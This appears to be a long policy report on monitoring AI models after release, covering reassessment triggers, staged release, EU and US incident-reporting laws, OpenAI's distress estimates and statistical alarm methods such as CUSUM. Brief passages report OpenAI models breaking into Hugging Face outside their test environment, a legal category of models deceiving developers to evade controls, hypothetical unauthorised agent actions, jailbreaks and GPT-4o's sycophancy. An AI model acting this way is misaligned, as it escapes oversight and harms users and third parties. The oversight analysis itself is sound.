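
### When an update should reopen the assessment

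Developers change their models after release much more often than Axon changes its Tasers. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Repeating every test after each update would be slow, but the April 2025 update shows the danger of treating a change as minor.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows risk assessment to continue after release, using evidence from monitoring and investigations of serious incidents. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise a model's risk report if further training changes its capabilities or if connecting it to new tools increases the risk. OpenAI must also consider, at least every six months, whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on automated tests to keep up with frequent updates,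 alongside more detailed reviews. The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so a model could pass that would otherwise have failed.

These rules work best for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. The GPT-4o update made the model more flattering without making it more capable, so a capability test might not have triggered a reassessment. A check every six months would also have come too late, since the episode lasted less than a week. The medical committee that assessed the Taser 10's new barb used a broader standard that included any increase in the risk of harm, and a similar standard would suit AI models. It would cover a new reward signal, a memory feature or a weaker filter, even if the model's capability scores stayed the same.

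A change in how people use a model can be as important as a change to the model. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This use had become more common over the previous year, so the risk may have grown even when the model stayed the same.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a developer repeats the full assessment only if an update increases the rate of harmful responses by more than 20 per cent over the previous version. Five updates that each add 15 per cent would double the rate (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01) without triggering a reassessment. If the developer instead compared each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, the second update would trigger a reassessment, because the combined increase would be 32 per cent.

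A newly discovered jailbreak can justify reassessing a model that has not been updated. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The draft criteria are how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. The scale could make arguments like the one in June easier to settle, but the draft does not specify a score at which a company should withdraw a model.

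### The case against staging

Staging delays the benefits of a model as well as its harms. OpenAI objected that government-controlled access kept its best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems, and said this arrangement should not become the long-term default. GPT-5.6 was approved for general release only 12 days after its preview began, but defenders without access may be worse off during that time if attackers can already use a comparable model.

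The argument for waiting was stronger with Mythos Preview. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws when Anthropic announced the restricted release, and fixing a flaw in widely used software protects people who have never used the model. Willison considered the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. The benefit depends on those teams fixing the flaws, so the number of flaws fixed would be a better measure of the programme than the number of organisations with access.

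Unequal access is harder to justify when the early users gain a commercial or political advantage. Many of the first organisations to use Mythos Preview were among the world's largest companies, and some of their smaller competitors had to wait. Verification programmes reduce the problem by letting others apply, but somebody still decides who qualifies. Conner warns of a hypothetical abuse in which an administration secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other.

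A company that decides when to release its own models also has a conflict of interest. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, with oversight from a committee of the board. The leaders who decide whether to delay a release would therefore lose revenue by delaying it. They sometimes delay anyway, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but leaders of a company under more financial pressure might not.

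Letting the government decide whether models can be released would reduce that conflict but could create others. The Trump administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic when it forced the company to withdraw its models. Loesel (2026) argued against government control of releases in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, noting that federal testers had been examining models before release under voluntary agreements since 2024. Those agreements gave the government information but left the decision with the companies. Conner would instead have Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Judges could review such a decision much more easily if Congress also specified what evidence would justify it.

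## Incident reporting for general-purpose AI models

Once a model is public, a developer or regulator can act only on harms that someone notices and reports. As of July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A California law requiring such reports took effect in January 2026, and New York's will take effect in January 2027.

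### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. An incident or malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) contains two incident-reporting duties. One, in Article 73, applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report an incident to the authorities in the country where it happened, normally within 15 days.

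This duty will have little effect for some time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not change Article 73's start date, but it postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by December 2027 will be covered only if their providers substantially modify them later. A recruitment tool sold to private employers in November 2027 and then left unchanged might therefore never come under the duty.

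The other duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. It has applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The office sent companies its first formal questions three weeks later, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it must send an initial report once they know or reasonably suspect that their model was involved in a serious incident. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms the code covers. They must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause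 analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The code also says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters assumed the code would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies may combine similar incidents in one report, so the number of reports will not equal the number of incidents. They must also include any pattern of near misses that seems connected to a serious incident, but they do not have to report a near miss on its own.

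### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power. It requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
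- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the incident must also involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crime by an AI acting autonomously, or loss of control.

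New York's RAISE Act is closely modelled on California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk.

| | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider | Normally 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No individual reports |
| EU, general-purpose models | Provider of a systemic-risk model | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No individual reports |
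| California | Frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developer | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the office |

New York's reporting period is much shorter than California's, but the two start at different points. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigated for three weeks before making that determination could report on day 24 and still meet New York's deadline.

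Members of the public can also report incidents in both states. The reports can be very short. According to IRMI, New York asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and asks whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither state asks how many people were using the model at the time.

California's public records law does not give people access to the incident reports. The state can share them with legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) reported that even those copies may omit whatever companies call trade secrets.

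No federal law overrides these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. A House draft reported in June would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a Senate draft would also override them. Both were still proposals in early December 2026.

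### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

His complaint does not prove that OpenAI broke the rules, since a company can publish a blog post first and still report on time. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A break-in is not by itself one of the Act's four harms, although the code covers serious cybersecurity breaches. In California, a developer would probably have to report a break-in that injured nobody only if the model had also deceived the developer in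 the way the law describes.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by 24 November. The Commission can therefore ask about incidents without waiting for a company's report, but only if it hears of them elsewhere.

### A small harm to two million people

Suppose an update makes a popular chatbot recommend slightly too much of a common cold remedy. Over ten days, two million people in Europe and the United States follow the advice and feel sick for a day. No single case is serious and nobody needs treatment, but together they lose about 5,500 years of good health.

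The table applies the rules for general-purpose models as if New York's were already in force. Article 73 would probably not apply, because a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system.

| Version of the event | EU report? | California or New York report? |
|---|---|---|
| Two million people feel sick for a day | No | No |
| One of them also suffers serious liver damage | Yes, within 15 days | No |
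| One of them dies | Yes, within 10 days | No |
| Sixty of them die | Yes, within 10 days | Probably not |
| Nobody is seriously ill, but a hacker caused the bad advice by altering the model's weights | Yes, within 5 days | Probably |

The EU reporting rules depend mostly on how badly someone was hurt, while the state laws also depend heavily on how the harm happened. Sixty deaths from bad medical advice would pass California's threshold of 50 but would not qualify, because the advice is not a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. A much milder injury might qualify if a hacker had altered the model's weights. This makes sense for laws aimed at catastrophes, but readers could infer very little about everyday harm from an empty California register.

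Even the EU's reporting duty depends on the company learning of an incident. If one in 100,000 of these users became seriously ill, there would be 20 cases, but each patient's doctor might assume it was an ordinary accidental overdose and never ask about a chatbot. The code does require companies to check news reports, social media and research for incidents, and to tell users how to report them, which should help.

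Most of the harm from OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was probably also too slight or too hard to trace to require a report under any of these laws.

### Public databases

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the best-known public record, the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors review submissions and link each incident to published accounts, mostly news articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor, whose software searches the news and groups articles about the same event.

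Both are useful for finding examples, and neither depends on a company's willingness to report. But they can only list what somebody has written about. A lawsuit over a teenager's death will lead to dozens of articles, but there may be none about a minor harm such as an upset stomach, even if it affects two million people. Both are also more likely to miss events in countries with few reporters, or in languages that the editors or software handle badly.

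It can be hard to say what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth et al., 2025), a review of more than 750 entries, found that some kinds of event do not fit well into a list of separate incidents. A fault that affects thousands of people over several months could be recorded as one entry or thousands.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents from the database in 2024, up 56 per cent in a year. The rise could reflect more harm, more use or more journalists covering AI. There is no good measure of overall AI use for calculating an incident rate. ChatGPT's growth is a poor substitute, because the database also covers things like driverless cars and faked videos, but its weekly users tripled from 100 million to 300 million over roughly the same period. If AI use as a whole had grown as fast, incidents per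 user would have fallen by almost half (1.56 ÷ 3 = 0.52).

### Confidential and near-miss reports

A company employee who sees a near miss may have good reasons to keep quiet, such as the risk of a lawsuit or of losing their job. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries for ideas about such problems. It compares mandatory with voluntary reporting, and agencies that can punish with agencies that cannot.

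The usual model for incident reporting is American aviation. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. NASA is well placed to receive the reports because it does not regulate the airlines. NASA warns that the number of reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report.

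Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose something similar for outside researchers who find flaws in AI models. They want a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith testing, and a shared system for sending a report of a flaw to every company whose model may share it. The proposal would suit jailbreaks well, since a technique that works on one model often works on others. It would help less with harms to users that develop slowly, because a researcher who tests a model briefly would not see them.

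Confidential reporting also has a drawback. A regulator that promises not to use reports for enforcement may learn more but be less able to punish violations. Confidential reporting therefore suits near misses better than serious injuries. A government could make reports of injuries compulsory and provide a protected channel for everything else.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated the share of weekly users, and of messages, that showed possible signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. No incident register contains estimates of how common such conversations are.

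The table converts these shares into numbers. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users that month. The message numbers are based on *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, which found that 700 million users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July. At the same rate, 800 million users would send about 20.6 billion a week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages | Messages a week |
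|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 2 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 10 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 6 million |

The same conversations can be reported as a small share of users or as a large number of people. The share of messages is smaller than the share of users because one message can be enough to flag a user, and most of that user's other messages may be about unrelated topics. For signs of psychosis or mania, the share of messages is one-seventh of the share of users.

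If everyone sent twice as many ordinary messages, the share of messages showing distress would halve, but 1.2 million people would still be talking about suicide. Counting people is therefore the better way to measure how many may need help. Counting messages is more useful for working out how often the model has to respond well.

The two suicide figures also cover slightly different things. The user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. So dividing ten million messages by 1.2 million people would not give a reliable number of messages per person.

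OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and difficult to measure. Even a small error rate could therefore distort its estimate. If its detection method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 (0.05 per cent), a third of the users counted as suicidal would be false positives. Missed cases would lower the estimate. Rounding adds uncertainty too, since 0.01 per cent of messages could be anywhere from about one million to three million a week.

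A weekly figure also does not determine the yearly total, which could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people appeared every week, to about 62 million, if they were different each week. Only OpenAI could work out the actual total.

OpenAI also tested its models on a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its updated GPT-5 model gave a response that met the company's standards 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9 per cent, and the number of bad responses a week should be lower than the 900,000 that rate would imply for ten million messages.

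### Why these figures do not show that ChatGPT caused harm

Many people are suicidal without ever using a chatbot. In the US government's 2023 *National Survey on Drug Use and Health*, about 1.4 per cent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each person's planning lasted about six weeks, roughly 0.15 per cent of adults would be planning suicide in any given week, the same as OpenAI's figure. Six weeks is a guess, and ChatGPT's users are not a sample of American adults. Still, OpenAI's figure is about what one might expect if ChatGPT had no effect.

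It does not show that ChatGPT is harmless either. Most people who are planning suicide may not tell a chatbot, in which case 0.15 per cent would be surprisingly high. ChatGPT could also make some users worse while persuading others to call a crisis line, leaving the total about the same.

To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different versions of the model, or none, and follow them for long enough to see what happened. A trial by Fang and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it used voice or text, not the amount of use, so the link with loneliness may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

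Growth in the number of users can also raise the counts, even if the risk to each user stays the same. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the share with signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15 per cent, that would be 1.35 million people, 150,000 more than in October.

### Lawsuits and newer duties

In a lawsuit, the parties dispute whether an AI model caused harm to a particular person. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In November 2025 families and users filed seven more lawsuits against the company.

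A court can examine one person's whole transcript, which is much better evidence about that person than a percentage of weekly users. Lawsuits cannot show how common such cases are, because people sue only when they know about the conversations, connect them to the harm and can find a lawyer. Lawsuits also leave out the transcripts of people who were helped.

From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The office will publish the data. This is a useful start, but the law does not require operators to report how many users they have. A company could report more referrals because more of its users were in distress, because it got better at noticing them, or because it gained users.

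### What companies publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on people who misuse their models, such as hackers and fraudsters. These reports describe selected cases in detail, which helps other companies' security teams, but they do not show how many similar cases went undetected. Anthropic also regularly publishes the number of accounts it has banned.

OpenAI's child safety reports include a more complete count. American companies must tell a national clearing house about any suspected child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold rise. Its weekly users roughly quadrupled over about the same period, so reports per user rose about 20-fold. OpenAI had also added more ways to upload images and improved its ability to check them, so the rise in reports per user does not show how much users'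 behaviour changed.

Companies often publish usage data as shares without totals. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that 2.9 per cent of conversations with its model Claude were emotional. Without the total number of conversations, nobody outside the company can work out how many conversations or people that represents. OpenAI's estimates were unusually informative because it had also announced its user numbers.

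Outsiders still cannot tell whether OpenAI's 0.15 per cent is better or worse than its rivals' rates, because there is no common definition of a conversation that shows suicidal planning, and most companies publish no figure at all. They also cannot work out how many of the people affected are children, how often the model responds badly in real conversations, or what happens to people afterwards. Even companies do not know what happens afterwards, since a user who stops writing may have recovered, died or switched to another chatbot.

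### Should companies have to disclose usage?

The main reason to require usage data is that incident counts are nearly meaningless without it. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish its user numbers to show investors its growth but give only percentages when it reports on suicide. California already requires similar data from robotaxi companies with deployment permits, which must report their mileage.

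Companies can fairly object that detailed figures would help competitors, particularly figures for individual products or business customers. The objection is weaker for broad totals. OpenAI has repeatedly announced its number of weekly users, and a regulator could publish rounded figures after a delay of a few months.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a company has to scan private conversations to count the ones about suicide. Many companies already do this for safety reasons, but a legal duty could push others to start, or to keep sensitive records for longer. A duty to publish only the total numbers of users, conversations and messages would avoid this, because companies can count messages without reading them.

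As with crash reports, requiring companies to count distressed users could make the most thorough companies appear the worst. If two companies' chatbots had the same number of distressed users, a company that detected 80 per cent of them would report four times as many as one that detected 20 per cent. A common test set with known answers would let a regulator measure the share of cases each company misses and adjust its count.

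No disclosure rule would cover everything, because developers of open-weight models cannot see what happens on other people's computers. They might know how many times people downloaded a model, but one download could serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. A rule limited to hosted services would still cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

It seems worth requiring companies to disclose basic usage totals now, since they already have the numbers and the risk to privacy is small. Mandatory estimates of distress should probably wait until there is an agreed way to measure it. Otherwise the published figures would differ mainly because companies had counted different things.

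## Choosing denominators and setting escalation triggers

Even if every company published its usage totals, someone would still have to choose which total to divide the incident count by, allow for unrecorded incidents, and decide in advance what result should slow or stop a deployment.

### Matching the denominator to the question

| Question | Taser denominator | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden? | Residents, by group or area | Users, by age group or country |
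| How risky is each act? | Uses or discharges | Conversations or agent tasks |
| Who overuses it? | Officers, or shifts with a Taser | Customers |
| Who is harmed repeatedly? | People facing a Taser | Users followed over time, and affected third parties |

An agent task is a job, such as fixing a bug, that an AI system carries out over many steps with little supervision. Here, a customer is a business that builds a model into its own product.

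The best unit for measuring risk can change as the technology improves. Suppose an AI agent takes one unauthorised action in every 10,000. If its tasks take 20 actions each, about 0.2 per cent of tasks will include an unauthorised action. If it later takes on tasks of 500 actions, the figure will be about 5 per cent, even though the rate per action hasn't changed. A customer deciding whether to hand over a task needs the rate per task, while an engineer comparing two versions of the agent may prefer the rate per action.

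Rates per operator can pick out people whose work is unusual. The inquiry into Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, commissioned a study of whether monitoring death rates could detect such a doctor. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes the results for 1,009 doctors between 1993 and 1999. Twelve, including Shipman, had death rates high enough to raise an alarm. Many of the deaths among the other 11 doctors' patients were in care homes, which probably explained the high rates.

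An officer on a firearms unit may use a Taser more often than a colleague in a quiet town, and a company running a crisis helpline will have more conversations about suicide than a shoe shop will. A high rate is a good reason to examine an officer's or company's work, but it doesn't show that they did anything wrong.

Counting people matters when the same person faces the technology repeatedly. Ten discharges could mean police shocked ten people once each or two people five times each, and the injury rate per discharge might be the same in both cases. With AI, the person harmed may never have used the system, like the owner of a website that an agent breaks into. Counts of users leave out these third parties, who also have no button in the app for reporting a bad response.

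Publishing several rates together helps to show which part of a process has changed. For Tasers:

injuries per resident = uses per resident × discharges per use × injuries per discharge

A police force that published only injuries per use could announce an improvement when its officers were merely drawing Tasers more readily.

The overall rate for an AI model can also fall because people start using it for different things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimated that 0.076 per cent of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Its broader measure, which included moderate cases and other ways a chatbot might undermine a user's judgement, was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and much lower for software development.

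Suppose a tenth of conversations are about relationships, and the rate is about 8 per cent for those and 0.2 per cent for everything else. The overall rate is then about 1 per cent. If an influx of programmers reduces relationships to a twentieth of conversations, the overall rate falls to about 0.6 per cent, although people asking about their relationships are no safer. Companies should therefore publish rates by topic as well as overall.

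### Estimating what is missing

If two lists record the same kind of incident, their overlap can help estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Statisticians call this capture–recapture, because ecologists use it to count animals. Suppose a chatbot company finds 40 dangerous responses through complaints and 60 through automatic log checks, with 20 on both lists. The company then knows of 80 dangerous responses.

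Complaints caught 20 of the 60 that the log checks found, or a third. If complaints also caught a third of all dangerous responses, the total must be three times the 40 complaints:

40 × 60 ÷ 20 = 120

So 40 dangerous responses are on neither list. With numbers this small, the total has a 95 per cent range of roughly 90 to 150 from chance alone.

This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an event no more or less likely to be on the other. The assumption often fails because some events are easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 100 serious incidents, of which each list independently catches 60 per cent, and 200 minor ones, of which each catches 10 per cent. Each list then contains 80 incidents, and 38 are on both. The formula gives a total of about 168, far below the true 300. Calculating the serious and minor incidents separately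 would give the right total, but the company would need to know which differences between incidents affect whether they are noticed.

Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, show how to test the effect of dependence. They use an odds ratio, θ, which compares the odds of being on the second list for events on the first list with the odds for events not on it. The number on neither list is then:

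θ × (events only on the first list × events only on the second) ÷ events on both

In the chatbot example, the number of missing responses is θ × 20 × 40 ÷ 20, or 40θ. If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and 40 responses are missing. If θ is 3, 120 are missing and the total is 200. If θ is 0.5, perhaps because the company skips log checks on conversations that someone has already complained about, 20 are missing. Researchers cannot determine θ from two lists alone, so they need a third list or evidence from similar cases.

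In *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, Banks, Couzens and Planty compared two federal lists of killings by American police, covering eight years between 2003 and 2011. Each list had about half of the estimated 7,427 killings, and 28 per cent were on neither. Lum and Ball pointed out that widely publicised killings were probably more likely to appear on both lists. Using the dependence found between lists of killings in five other countries, they raised the total to about 10,000. The adjustment depends on how well the comparison with countries such as Syria and Colombia holds, but in most of the pairs of lists they examined, a killing on one list was more likely to be on the other, so the original figure was probably too low.

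Dependence between lists matters much less when one list is nearly complete. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared death certificates from 2015 with a list The Guardian had compiled from news reports. It found 599 deaths only on the newspaper's list, 36 only in the official data and 487 in both, which implied another 44 in neither. Even with the strongest dependence Lum and Ball had reported, the estimated total rose only from 1,166 to 1,233. The official data classified just 6 of 46 Taser deaths as caused by police, compared with 434 of 920 gun deaths, so death certificates are a particularly poor way to count Taser deaths.

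A police force trying to estimate unrecorded Taser injuries should therefore use lists with different origins. Hospital records and use reports would be better than complaints and referrals, since a complaint can lead to a referral. An AI company has a similar problem if it trains its automatic checker on past complaints, because the checker will tend to find what users already report. Capture–recapture also cannot estimate harms that could not have reached one of the lists, such as a gradual worsening of a user's judgement that neither the user nor the checker detects.

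### Kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Taser example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | Someone dies after a discharge | A model breaks into an outside organisation |
| Rate | Hospital admissions per discharge exceed a limit | Dangerous responses per conversation exceed a limit |
| Group difference | Prolonged shocks are twice as common for one ethnic group | False alerts are twice as common for one ethnic group |
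| Modification | The manufacturer changes the dart | The developer adds a reward signal or a new tool |
| Missing report | A device log shows a shot, but there is no use report | A developer does not file a monthly return |

A single-event trigger suits harms so serious that one case justifies an outside review. It needs no denominator and leaves little room for argument about statistics, but minor harms won't set it off, no matter how many occur. A modification trigger can take effect before anyone gets hurt, provided the rule defines which changes count.

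Triggers based on differences between groups are hard to set because the numbers are often small. As in the facial recognition tests, a rule that requires statistical significance can miss a large disparity, but a rule that reacts to any difference would constantly go off by chance. A sensible compromise would be to restrict the technology when there is good evidence of a large difference, and to require more testing when the difference looks large but the evidence is weak. Police can collect more evidence with volunteers, as in those tests, without waiting for more false alerts.

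A missing-report trigger prompts a check when expected reports do not arrive. If a police force normally reports three injuries a quarter and nothing has changed, the chance of a quarter with none is only about 5 per cent. After such a quarter, someone should check whether officers are still filling in their forms. Banks and colleagues estimated 7,427 killings by assuming that agencies that sent no reports had no deaths. When they assumed instead that those agencies had deaths at a similar rate to the others, the estimate rose to 9,937.

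### Setting a rate trigger

Suppose an AI service normally has four serious incidents a week, and they occur independently. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k incidents in a week:

e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ ÷ k!

The chance of nine or more incidents is about 2.1 per cent. If a company checks every week and the rule calls for a review after nine incidents, it should expect about 1.1 false alarms a year (52 × 0.021). If 40 companies used the same rule and had the same expected number of incidents, a regulator would receive about 44 false alarms a year.

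A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also delay the detection of real problems. With a threshold of nine, if incidents doubled to eight a week, the company would have a 41 per cent chance of noticing in any given week and would take about two and a half weeks on average. The right threshold depends on what follows an alarm. An extra false alarm matters little if the response is to read 20 transcripts, but much more if it is to withdraw a service that millions of people use.

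### Checking repeatedly

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart deals with repeated checking by carrying evidence forward from week to week. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* credits the method to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. Factories used it for quality control before doctors adopted it. A simple version for the AI service would update a running total each week:

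new total = old total + incidents − 6, or zero if the result is negative

Six is halfway between the normal four incidents a week and the eight that would follow a doubling. The total therefore tends to fall back to zero at the normal rate and climb at the doubled rate. If the alarm level is five, weekly counts of 4, 7, 8 and 8 give totals of 0, 1, 3 and 5, so the alarm comes in the fourth week even though no week had nine incidents.

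| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Nine or more incidents in a week | 47 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Ten or more incidents in a week | 123 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| CUSUM total reaches five | 173 weeks | 3.1 weeks |

The CUSUM chart detects a doubling sooner than the ten-incident rule and causes fewer false alarms. The nine-incident rule detects a doubling slightly sooner than the chart, but causes more than three times as many false alarms.

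Another version updates the chart after every case instead of every week. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the score for each case. If the acceptable risk is θ₀ and the unacceptable risk is θ₁, a harmful case adds ln(θ₁ ÷ θ₀) and a harmless one adds ln((1 − θ₁) ÷ (1 − θ₀)), which is negative. For a Taser with an acceptable serious injury rate of 1 per cent and an unacceptable rate of 2 per cent, each serious injury adds 0.69 and each discharge without one subtracts about 0.01, so it takes about 68 discharges without a serious injury to offset one with.

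Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend this approach for monitoring surgeons, with adjustment for how ill each patient was. They warn that pooling results over time before checking them can delay the detection of problems. A police force that reviewed Taser injuries once a year would risk the same delay.

A CUSUM chart will cause a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Some sequential tests instead keep the chance of ever having a false alarm below a fixed level, such as 5 per cent, however often people look at the results, but they usually detect problems more slowly. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes several such methods for AI models already in use, including one for cases where the correct answers arrive late.

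Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have used CUSUM charts to monitor deaths in English hospitals for 122 diagnoses and procedures. They set each chart's threshold to give a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018, *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*). Across about 135 hospital trusts, that still meant up to 17 false alarms a year (135 × 122 × 0.001). Over nearly three years, chance alone might have caused 19 per cent of the alerts.

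After an alert, the risk of death fell by an average of 61 per cent within nine months. But much of the fall came before hospitals could have finished investigating, and some may have been regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually bad results to be followed by more normal ones. In the AI example, a week that reached nine incidents by chance would be followed, on average, by a week of four, a 56 per cent fall, even if the company did nothing. A company or police force that changes its training after an alert should therefore not assume the training caused the improvement.

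Even a well-designed chart can detect a change only after some harm has happened. Spiegelhalter and Best note that a CUSUM chart could in theory have detected Shipman at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. By then he had killed about 64 of his roughly 260 confirmed or probable victims. Rate triggers therefore supplement single-event triggers and testing rather than replace them.

### Why AI incidents are not independent

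All these calculations become less reliable when one incident makes others more likely. If a police officer misuses a Taser in Leeds, an officer in Cardiff will usually behave no differently that day. But an AI developer can send an update to every copy of a model at once, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Users can also share a jailbreak online, and hundreds of people can try it within hours.

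Suppose the AI service still has four incidents a week on average, but they arrive in batches of four, with one batch expected each week. Nine or more incidents in a week would then require at least three batches, and the chance of that is about 8 per cent instead of 2.1 per cent. The weekly rule would go off about four times a year without any lasting change in the risk.

Raising the threshold would reduce these alarms, but a batch of incidents may come from a serious fault. It would be better to count distinct causes as well as incidents, so that 200 people using one jailbreak count as 200 incidents with one cause. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2011) also proposes allowing for overdispersion, which is more variation between organisations or periods than the simple formula predicts.

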